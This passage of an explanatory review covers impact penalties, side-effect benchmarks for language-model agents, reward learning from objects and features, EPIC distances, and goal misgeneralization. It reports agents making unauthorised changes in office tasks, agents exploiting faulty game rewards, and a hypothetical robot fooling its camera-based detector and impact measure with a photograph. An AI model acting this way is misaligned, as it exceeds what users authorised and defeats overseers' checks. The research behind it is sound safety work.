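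For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring impact as a distance in the model's latent space, which would take little computation. He expects that agents using tools for hours will need richer data than short chats do. The objection to the autoencoder applies here too, because a change that the latent space barely represents would get almost no penalty.

### Penalties and side effects in language-model agents

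*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tests a penalty of this type on language models. It replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers, weaker models that each judge one aspect of a proposed action. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for a cautious baseline action.

The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, also adjusts automatically. The designer sets a target rate of violations, and $\lambda$ rises after each violation and falls after each step without one. In the text-game experiment, with a target of 10%, one violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation.

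The experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with human annotations for harms such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five instances of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no "do nothing" action, so Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest violations as the baseline and counted only violations beyond it. The table gives averages over ten runs of one game, with 100 steps per run.

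| Setting | Rate of avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The penalty roughly halved the violations with little or no loss of reward. Rewards varied between runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. In a second test, on software engineering tasks, unwanted outcomes also stayed close to the target rate.

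Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations will not exceed the target if the baseline is safe and every other action gets some penalty. An action that all the overseers score exactly like the baseline gets no penalty, however large $\lambda$ becomes. The guarantee therefore depends on the overseers' features, which the designers chose by naming five ethical concerns. It also depends on detecting violations after they happen, which another instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in this experiment. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes because it controls an average rate.

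*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often language-model agents cause side effects in office work, but does not test any penalty to prevent them. Its benchmark has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and any other change counts as a side effect, much as in whitelisting. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

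Many of these cases came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The agents were supposed to ask which one the user meant, but 38.8% of the time they acted without asking. The average rate on the other tasks was 8.4%. The benchmark records which object the agent changed, which of its fields changed, and whether anyone outside the organisation could see the result, but it does not estimate how harmful each change was. If an agent asked to cancel one meeting also cancels the rest of the series, that counts as a side effect even though the agent has completed the task.

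## Predicting reward from objects and attributes

In SafeLife, the auxiliary goal was a learned number with no known meaning. A designer who wants to give a robot a goal in a new house needs features with known meanings, such as whether a mug is clean. Object-oriented decision processes let agents carry over what they learned about how the world behaves to new settings. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward carries over too.

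StateFactory is a method that scores how close an agent is to its goal in a text-based world, without any training on the task or the environment.

### From text to reward

1. A language model reads the text that follows each action and lists the objects that matter to the task, with attributes such as location or temperature. An object that drops out of view keeps its last recorded attributes.
2. The language model also rewrites the task as a list of objects with the attributes they should have at the end. It may later replace "a mug" with the particular mug the agent has found, or add the next stage of a task that has stages. It may not add a step just because the step would help.
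3. An embedding model compares the two lists. It turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and phrases with similar meanings should get similar numbers.

If the goal mentions $K$ objects, the reward is

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_i\bigl[\text{sim}(d_k,d_i)\times\psi(k,i)\bigr]$$

For each goal object $k$, the method finds the object $i$ in the current state that fits best. Fit depends on two factors. The first is the similarity between the two objects' descriptions, such as "mug" and "cup". The second, $\psi(k,i)$, is the average similarity between their attribute values. Because attribute names may differ, the method first pairs each goal attribute with object $i$'s attribute with the most similar name, such as "location" with "place".

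Suppose the goal is a clean mug in the cabinet, and the cabinet already contains a clean plate. The similarities below are invented.

| Object in the current state | Description | Cleanliness | Location | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty mug on the counter | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Clean mug in the robot's gripper | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Clean mug in the cabinet | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Clean plate in the cabinet | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

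The plate has the right attributes but scores lower than the dirty mug because it is the wrong object. As the robot washes the mug and puts it away, the reward rises from 0.36 to 0.54 and then to 0.90. A reward given only for success would stay at zero until the last step.

### Expert runs and random runs

To test the method, Shen and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,454 runs from five text worlds. The worlds are AlfWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments), WebShop (shopping tasks), BlocksWorld (stacking puzzles) and TextWorld (adventure games). Half of the runs succeed.

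The successful runs follow an expert, with a few random actions added before or after. The reference reward rises in equal steps along the expert's route until it reaches 1. In one AlfWorld task, the agent must put a hot potato on the dining table, which takes the expert six actions. Walking to the counter where the potato lies therefore earns 1/6, the same as heating it. The failed runs consist of random actions and earn little or no reward.

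So the reference reward measures progress along one route, which is not quite the same as how close the world is to the goal. Reaching the counter counts as progress, but the potato is still cold and just as far from the table. The failures are also easy to recognise because they come from a random agent, which achieves little. The benchmark doesn't include a competent agent that almost succeeds, or one that succeeds but breaks something on the way.

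### The distance between two reward functions

Comparing predicted and reference rewards number by number would be misleading, since doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Comparing the agents that the rewards produce can mislead too. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

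They propose comparing the reward functions directly, using a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It begins by removing potential shaping, which is any bonus of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ gives each state a number. Over a whole run these bonuses cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so they don't change which policies are optimal. The corrected reward is

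$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

where capital letters inside the brackets stand for states and actions drawn at random. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 between rewards that differ only by scale, a constant or shaping, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes as policy-preserving changes. It is about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In the example, suppose the user's rewards for entering A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the learned rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5. If the sample contains all three equally often, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5, although the agent goes to A under either reward.

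Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, which is how much an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. With $R_1$ as the true reward, the regret is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

Here $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the rewards. $K$, which is at least 1, grows when the sample contains too few of the transitions that the optimal agents would make. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. At a distance of 0.30 and a typical reward size of one half, the bound is at least 2.4 times that maximum, so it guarantees nothing. Distances of this size are useful for ranking methods, but not for showing that an agent would be safe.

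Later work found other weaknesses in EPIC. *STARC* (2023) proves that it gives no general upper bound on worst-case regret, measured relative to the range of returns the agent could get. One reason is that the sample may consist mostly of impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping from the cellar to the attic in one step. Two rewards can agree on all of those and disagree on the few that occur. Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions on purpose, because such transitions may become possible in another environment. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this tests learned rewards outside their training data, where they are inaccurate.

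### StateFactory against judges and trained models

The closest comparison is with a language-model judge, which reads the whole history of a run and estimates progress from 0 to 100. Both methods in the table use the language model gpt-oss-20b with medium reasoning effort. The numbers are EPIC distances from the reference reward, so lower is better.

| World | StateFactory | Judge |
|---|---|---|
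| AlfWorld | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.288 | 0.391 |
| WebShop | 0.286 | 0.374 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.427 | 0.363 |
| TextWorld | 0.201 | 0.115 |
| Average | 0.297 | 0.322 |

StateFactory's average distance is 8% lower than the judge's, but the judge does better in two of the five worlds. Shen and colleagues also report that StateFactory's distance is 60% lower than that of VLWM-critic, an existing model trained to evaluate progress. That puts the critic's distance at about 0.74, slightly worse than that of a reward with no correlation.

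They also trained their own reward models, using 35,000 pairs of runs for each world. Each model did better than StateFactory in the world it was trained on (0.212 in AlfWorld), but its distance rose by 138% on average in unfamiliar worlds. This is good evidence that the trained models had learned local patterns instead of a general notion of progress. It is weaker evidence that representing objects and attributes helps, because the trained models had only 1.5 billion parameters, while StateFactory used a language model with about 20 billion. The judge, which used the same large model without an explicit list of objects, came much closer to StateFactory.

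### What objects and attributes add

The researchers also varied the description that the embedding model compares with the goal.

| Description of the state | Average distance | BlocksWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text from the environment | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Sentences about relevant facts | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Sentences grouped by object | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Objects with separate attributes | 0.30 | 0.43 |

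About half of the total improvement comes from removing irrelevant text, before any division into objects. Grouping by object matters most in BlocksWorld, where many sentences mention the same few blocks. The reward from raw text there had an EPIC distance of 0.88, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.55, so it tended to fall as the agent made progress. Removing irrelevant text brought the correlation to roughly zero, and grouping by object raised it to about 0.6.

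Separating attributes helps because one phrase can combine several facts. In "blue mug on the table", the colour affects the similarity score even when only the location matters. The benefit was largest in WebShop, where the distance fell from 0.40 to 0.29, presumably because shoppers ask for several attributes at once.

A structured description also needs a capable model to write it. With Qwen3-14B in place of gpt-oss-20b, the full method's average distance was 0.58, no better than raw text in the table. With gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, its distance was 0.36, worse than the judge's 0.324 at the same setting. The method's advantage over the judge therefore depended on how much reasoning the model did.

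The embedding model can fail too. One of the five tested scored "The tissuebox 1 is examined" as more similar to a sentence about the box being on a side table than to one about holding it under a lamp. It apparently compared topics instead of facts, and StateFactory's distance rose to 0.45 with this model. A household robot with the same flaw would treat "the vase is intact" and "the vase is broken" as nearly the same because both are about a vase.

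### Choosing actions with the reward

A reward that matches a reference should also help an agent to act. The researchers added StateFactory to ReAct, a standard method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. The agent picked three to five promising actions at each step, predicted what each would lead to, and received a score for each based on

$$\text{Score}(s_{t+1},g)-\text{Score}(s_t,g)$$

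minus a penalty for repeating itself, where $g$ is the goal. Apart from that penalty, this is potential shaping with $\gamma=1$, so the agent gains nothing by undoing and redoing the same step.

| World | ReAct alone | With StateFactory |
|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 34.3% | 56.0% |
| BlocksWorld | 85.0% | 93.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 22.6% | 35.0% |

The gains are large, but the second agent also had a shortlist of actions, predictions of their results and the penalty for repetition. To find out how much the object-level reward contributed, one would have to test an agent that had the same aids but got its scores from the language-model judge.

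### Harms that no goal mentions

If the robot knocks a vase off the counter on its way to the cabinet with the clean mug, the reward is still 0.90, because the goal doesn't mention a vase. A list of objects and attributes looks like a natural basis for an impact measure, such as whitelisting, that would penalize this kind of side effect.

But StateFactory's list would probably not contain the vase. Its instructions tell the language model to leave out anything that doesn't clearly affect whether the task can be completed, and to exclude a fact when in doubt. This filtering accounts for the largest improvement in the experiment on descriptions, but it removes the objects that an impact measure needs. Even if the vase were on the list, it would still be listed as "intact" if it fell over out of the robot's sight. The results therefore support object-level descriptions for stating goals, but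 they don't show that a language model can keep a reliable list of everything the robot might damage.

The text worlds also make the first step easy because their developers have already divided each scene into named things, such as "mug 1" and "cabinet 2". A robot with a camera would have to do this itself. The tasks all have goals that a designer can specify as a target state, but a list of final attributes can't express goals like "drive well" or "don't wake the baby while you clean".

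The method has an advantage over SafeLife's learned number for auxiliary goals. A designer could write "flowers in the vase" and immediately get a reward function for it in any house where the language model can describe the vase. The vase would stay on the list because the goal mentions it. The agent would still have to estimate how well it could achieve this goal, and the designer would still have to think of flowers or something else that needs a vase.

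### Hand-built detectors and replaceable rewards

In an older approach, engineers write the features instead of language models. *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated robot arm with hard-coded detectors for facts such as whether the red block is in the gripper, on the table or in its bin. Each combination of detector outputs is an abstract state. A reward machine is a graph of these states, with a reward for each move between them. The experimenters built the graph from demonstrations of the task.

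Let $d$ be the number of moves from an abstract state to the goal. The state's potential is $\gamma^d$, and the reward for a move is the usual shaping bonus, $\gamma$ times the new state's potential minus the old state's potential. A move towards the goal earns $\gamma\cdot\gamma^{d-1}-\gamma^d=0$. An action that changes nothing earns $\gamma\cdot\gamma^d-\gamma^d$, which is −0.147 when $\gamma=0.7$ and the goal is two moves away. The best policy therefore earns zero, and every wasted action earns a negative reward.

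The arm's hardest task was to put three coloured blocks into their bins. An agent with both the abstract state and the shaped reward learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps. With the shaped reward alone, it needed 10,000 steps to reach an acceptable success rate, and with the abstract state alone it never learned a good policy. Experiments with two blocks suggest why the abstract state helps. An agent that saw only the image often confused picking up with putting down, because the right choice depended on how many blocks lay on the table. After the experimenters made the blocks change colour whenever the gripper held one, the agent learned just as well without the abstract state. So a feature can help an agent even when the image contains the same information.

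The detectors record only what the engineers thought of, and the graph is for one task. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) makes the task easier to replace. The agent learns to predict its environment from images and to estimate a few properties chosen by the user, such as the agent's coordinates. The user writes the reward as a function of these properties. If the goal is one square of a grid and the agent is 90% sure that each of its coordinates matches the goal's, it estimates a $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ chance that it has reached the goal. To set a new goal, the user replaces the function without changing the rest of the model.

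After training on one goal in each of five simulated environments, the agent planned for new goals without further learning. It succeeded in 75.6% of the tests, compared with 79.3% for the same planner with a perfect simulator. The agent had the true values of the properties throughout this training, and when it had them only at a few places, such as the centre of each room, it succeeded in 69.6% of the tests. Tamassia and colleagues assume that the environment behaves the same way for every task, so their experiment shows transfer to new goals but not to new environments. They also point out that a new task must be expressible in the chosen properties. In their version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the only properties are the positions of the boxes, so a user could not ask the agent to end up in a particular corner.

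### Whether anyone can write the objective

All these methods assume that somebody can state the goal. One AI researcher argued in 2022 that this is close to impossible for complex goals in the real world, and that agents will therefore have to learn their objectives from examples. The researcher considered an agent that is supposed to fill the universe with paperclips, and asked what a hand-written objective for it would take as input.

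If the objective's input is what the agent observes, the designer has to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like. The agent would also lose utility whenever it looked away from its paperclips, even to make more. New or broken sensors would change the meaning of the objective. If the input is instead the agent's internal model of the world, paperclips out of sight still count. But the designer would have to understand the internal concepts of a far more capable system before it exists, and the objective could break whenever the system revised those concepts, as in de Blanc's ontological crises. Chess and Go don't have this problem because their rules fix both the concepts and the goal. The researcher admits that this doesn't prove such an objective is impossible to write.

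A third option in the argument is to write the objective in human concepts and translate it into the system's internal ones. If the system learns the translation from examples, the researcher counts this as a learned objective with an extra step. StateFactory works much like this. People write "a clean mug in the cabinet", and a learned language model and embedding model connect those words with the state of the kitchen. This seems better than learning the whole objective, because people can read the list and see that it contains a mug. But they can't as easily check whether the embedding model gives the right similarity for every phrase.

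An agent can also exploit errors in the learned parts. If it considers many plans, it will tend to find those that the reward model overrates, since this is often easier than doing the task. The planning experiments with StateFactory hardly test for this, because the agent compared at most five candidate actions at a time. However, people can correct a learned objective by adding examples, which would be harder with a fixed formula over concepts that the system no longer uses.

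## Missing and misleading features in robots and games

A reward made of readable features still fails if it lacks the one that matters. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over somebody's laptop. When the owner pushes the arm to one side, the robot treats the push as evidence about what the owner wants and adjusts the weights in its linear reward. But if none of its features refers to the laptop, it can only adjust the weights of other features.

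### Crediting the wrong feature

Let $\tau$ be the path the robot planned and $\tau_H$ the path after the push, and let $\Phi$ add up each feature along a path. Written for rewards instead of costs, the robot's update is

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\bigl[\Phi(\tau_H)-\Phi(\tau)\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\alpha$ sets how far one push can move them. Suppose the push moves the arm away from the laptop and also lowers it a little. The numbers below are invented.

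| Feature, summed along the path | Planned path | After the push | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Closeness to the laptop | 6 | 1 | −5 |

With $\alpha=0.1$, the formula changes the two weights by −0.2 and −0.5. People find it easier to correct one feature at a time, so Bobu and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that changed most. A robot with both features therefore learns to keep the cup away from the laptop. A robot with only the height feature attributes the whole correction to height, so it will carry the next cup lower but still over the laptop. If the push had not changed the cup's height, this robot's weight would have stayed the same.

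### Teaching the missing feature

To detect a missing feature, the robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push. It assumes that a person picks a path with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the path's total reward. With a large $\beta$ the person nearly always picks the best path, and with $\beta=0$ all paths are equally likely. A push that no weights explain well leads to a low estimate of $\beta$, and the robot asks for help if the estimate falls below a set threshold. In the example, the small drop in height partly explains the push, so a robot with a low threshold might proceed without help and learn the wrong objective.

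The person helps by providing feature traces. In each trace, they move the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. A neural network then learns to give each state a number that decreases along every trace. A trace of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, gives the network 741 ordered pairs for training. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to update that weight.

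Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real seven-joint robot arm, in three tasks that each had one feature missing. For comparison, another network learned the reward from full demonstrations of the task. With up to ten traces or ten demonstrations, the reward learned from traces was always closer to the true one, although the demonstrations contained more states.

The user study took place in a simulator because of the pandemic. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, dragged a simulated arm with a cursor and gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, distance from the laptop, and a comfortable distance from a person. The learned features had much smaller errors than untrained networks and did not differ significantly from an expert's (p = 0.096), though a study of twelve people could easily miss a modest difference. Rewards built on these features were more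 accurate than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

However, the experimenters told the participants which features to teach, and an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. The experimenters also trained each network on positions alone or on orientations alone, because a network with access to both learned accidental correlations. So people still decided which part of the state was relevant. Bobu and colleagues add that a person might not know how to teach an abstract feature such as comfort.

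### Selecting features with language

An instruction can name the relevant feature directly. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) combines instructions with demonstrations. Its robot carries a mug across a scene with a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the state. If a demonstrator's path curves around the laptop, they may want the robot to stay far from the laptop, stay close to the person, or just follow curved paths.

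GPT-4o, a language model, reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). These marks form a mask $m$. Training then penalises the reward model $r$ for reacting to irrelevant numbers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j=1}^{19}(1-m_j)\,\bigl|r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\bigr|$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to its $j$-th number. Replacing irrelevant numbers with zeros would be simpler, but if a useful number were wrongly marked irrelevant, its information would be lost completely. With the penalty, the model can still use that number if the demonstrations provide enough evidence that it matters.

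In simulation, each of five features could have a positive, negative or zero weight, which gives $3^5-1=242$ preferences. Hwang and colleagues trained their models on 40 preferences and fine-tuned them on 30 others. They scored each model by how often it ranked the better of two paths higher. A model that received the instructions but no masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as one that also received masks.

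They also tried vague instructions such as "Stay away". GPT-5 compared each demonstration with the shortest path and suggested what the person had meant. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. In the table, precision is the share of numbers the model marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
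|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o missed no relevant numbers, but about a fifth of those it marked were irrelevant. Marking too many is probably safer than marking too few, because an extra number mainly increases the amount of data needed, while a missing one may be what the person cares about. Clarifying vague instructions removed many of the extra numbers, but GPT-4o also missed slightly more of the relevant ones.

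Hwang and colleagues then collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts on a real robot arm. When the models chose paths for preferences they had not trained on, the masked model's shortfall from the best path was 44.8% smaller than that of the model without masks. But a mask can only select from the 19 numbers. If somebody leaves a phone on the table, none of the numbers describes it, so the mask can't mark it as relevant.

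*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that lets a language model change the list of features. If a user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds a feature for the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The language model writes the code that computes each new feature, but the weights still come from demonstrations.

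On seven grid tasks that needed different combinations of these edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored 1 when adding was enough, but 0.59 when the task required broadening a feature. In a second test, a simulated arm received five corrections in a row while the objects on the table changed. FLEX maintained its performance, but the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

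FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, so it works less well for unusual preferences. It also assumes every correction is about which features matter, so it ignores the "even further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop". Removing features can also cause problems. For example, once the bowl is off the list, the reward may no longer penalize the arm for hitting it.

### Asking which features may change

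A robot can also ask before it does something wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that detects which features its teacher left unclear and asks about them to learn their weights. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe an agent that asks whether it may change a feature at all.

Their agent sorts features into free ones, which it may change; locked ones, which it may not; and unknown ones, which it treats as locked until a person says otherwise. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet and makes it dirty. On other routes the robot has to open a door, and on some of those it also has to move a box that may contain something fragile.

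The robot first works out its best route for different combinations of locked features. It ignores any unknown feature that none of these routes would change, such as a box that is never worth moving. That leaves four features to ask about. If the robot may ask only one question, about at most $k$ features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret:

$$\text{MR}(q)=\max_{q',\,c}\,\bigl[u(q',c)-u(q,c)\bigr]$$

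Here $q$ is the set of features the robot asks about, $q'$ is another set it could have asked about, $c$ is the set of features the person would allow it to change, and $u$ is the value of the best route permitted after the answer. The formula finds the case in which asking about $q$ instead of $q'$ loses the most value.

Suppose, in a simplified version, that the robot has four options. Crossing the carpet and moving a box is worth 10, crossing the carpet and going around the box is worth 9, opening a door is worth 8, and taking the long route that changes nothing is worth 2. The robot may ask about two of the three features.

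| Question | Worst case: the person would allow | Best result with another question | Result with this question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and box | Only the door | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Carpet and door | Carpet and box | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Box and door | Carpet and box | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door but not the box. The best route involves moving the box, but that gains only 1, so the robot doesn't ask about it.

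The rule needs a complete model of the environment, though not probabilities for the person's answers. Zhang and colleagues also assume that permission to change one feature doesn't depend on the other features, though they note that a person may accept open interior doors only if the exterior doors stay closed. Their method also needs a known safe route to start from. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up, drops that requirement and tries to minimize the average number of questions needed to find a safe route or prove that none exists.

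Turner's objection to the 2018 method still applies here: the robot may break a vase without asking if nobody has listed it.

### Features that agree during training

An agent can also learn from a correct reward and still follow the wrong feature. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these and then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

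Let $\phi_{\text{coin}}$ be 1 when the agent reaches the coin and $\phi_{\text{end}}$ be 1 when it reaches the end. In training, both become 1 at the same time, so rewards of $10\,\phi_{\text{coin}}$ and $10\,\phi_{\text{end}}$ give the agent the same experience, however many levels of the same kind it plays. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier to learn with their network and training method.

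In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal. A low score isn't enough to show this, because the agent may have become incompetent instead. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also measures how agents perform on levels where the two goals agree, and how well they achieve the suspected wrong goal.

A high score can also be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but it probably came across most of those coins by accident, since a baseline for collecting coins in passing reached 55.50%.

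More varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents pursued the coin much more often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. These changes are easy to make, but designers must first suspect which two features the agent might confuse.

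Sometimes the training reward doesn't determine which feature is right. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training reward was consistent with either.

### Following the wrong paddle

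Pong, a video game version of table tennis, poses a similar problem. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions people can inspect. Each agent receives a list of objects with properties such as position and colour. Fixed functions compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed, and a decision tree uses these values to choose an action.

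The tree for Pong showed that the agent placed its paddle by looking at the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so their heights have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal.

When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent but let it keep playing, the agent's score fell to the level of random play. Standard neural-network agents failed in the same way. A common tool for explaining such networks highlights the parts of the image that influence a decision. It had marked the ball and both paddles, so it had not revealed the problem.

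Delfosse and colleagues repaired the inspectable agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The new agent could play both versions of the game. Unlike the robot arm, which needed an extra feature, this agent did better with one fewer. Someone still had to read the tree and recognise that the agent should not be following the opponent's paddle.

Another game in the same study, Kangaroo, has a faulty objective. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learn to stay there and punch them. More varied levels or fewer features wouldn't fix this, because the agents are doing what the points reward. Delfosse and colleagues instead added a reward based on the distance to the joey, and the agent then completed the level.

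One way to tell the two faults apart is to check the reward for the unwanted behaviour. An agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, and neither does a Pong agent that misses the ball, so in those games the objective is right but the policy is wrong. In Kangaroo, the unwanted behaviour gets a high reward, so the objective is wrong. The objective is also wrong in the laptop example, because the robot's reward is no lower when the cup passes over the laptop.

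This matters for impact measures because a network usually has to estimate attainable utility. Suppose the auxiliary goal is "vase intact", and in training the vase was intact whenever the cupboard door was closed. Even though the designer chose the right goal, the network may learn to estimate whether the vase is intact from whether the door is closed.

### Altered Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in 17 Atari games. They changed the games' memory to create about 30 variations, most of which should be no harder for a person. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, they made the opponent stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent.

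Every type of agent did significantly worse on the altered games overall. The inspectable agents from the Pong study dropped the least, by 20%. Objects and relations therefore seem to help, but they don't prevent shortcuts. One neural-network agent, IMPALA, still scored above human level on average.

Blüml and colleagues also had 128 people each practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and one variation. People adapted far better than the agents did, so it is unlikely that the variations were simply harder. But a wrong goal may not explain every drop in the agents' performance. An agent that sees unfamiliar colours may stop playing sensibly, which Langosco and colleagues would count as a failure of skill.

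### Features read from a camera

In the Atari studies, the inspectable agents received nearly perfect information about objects from the game's memory, but a household robot has to work from a camera. In 2019, Turner argued in *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want* that relying on a camera can make an objective fail even when the designer has chosen sensible features.

His example is an agent that earns a reward for each blue pixel in its current camera image. If it can put a solid blue picture in front of its camera, it does best to look at that forever rather than go and look at blue objects. A commenter describes a similar agent that is meant to gather blue blocks in a room and earns a reward for seeing blue. This reward may work if the agent can only carry blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint.

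Turner doesn't blame the crude choice of feature, because a reward function would fail even if it rated every image exactly as a wise and moral person would after long thought. It would fail because many different world states produce the same image. A completely black image might mean that the lights are off or that something terrible is happening in the dark, and nobody can rate it without knowing which.

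Detecting a feature is therefore different from the feature being present. Suppose a robot earns 1 at the end of the day if its detector reports an intact vase. By guarding the vase, the robot can keep it safe with a probability of 0.9. By taping a photograph of the vase over the lens, it can make the detector report an intact vase with certainty. The photograph earns 1 and guarding earns 0.9, however accurate the detector is on ordinary images. Tests of accuracy use images that the designer collected, but the robot can choose what its camera sees. (A learned detector can also miss real damage, as autoencoders do when they omit small changes.)

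The same trick can defeat an impact measure. If the auxiliary goal is "the camera shows an intact vase", a robot that breaks the vase can still achieve the goal just as well with a photograph of it intact. The robot's attainable utility doesn't drop, so the measure doesn't penalize it.

Turner limits the argument to rewards that depend on the current observation or the last few. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that can see the whole state. It also doesn't apply to methods in which people judge longer sequences of behaviour, because a person who watches the robot tape up the photograph knows not to trust the next image.

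A commenter suggested basing the reward on the agent's model of the world instead of its camera image, which raises the pointers problem again. The commenter was fairly optimistic about finding human concepts in such a model, because researchers had already found some of these concepts inside trained networks.

Turner asked whether these concepts would be precise enough for an agent that was supposed to make as many diamonds as possible, since it would exploit any error in them. The commenter compared this to the way tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, and proposed that the agent keep track of its uncertainty and aim only for clear cases. Such an agent might recognise only diamonds with the usual shape. Similarly, a robot that protected only clear cases of vases might not protect an oddly shaped one.
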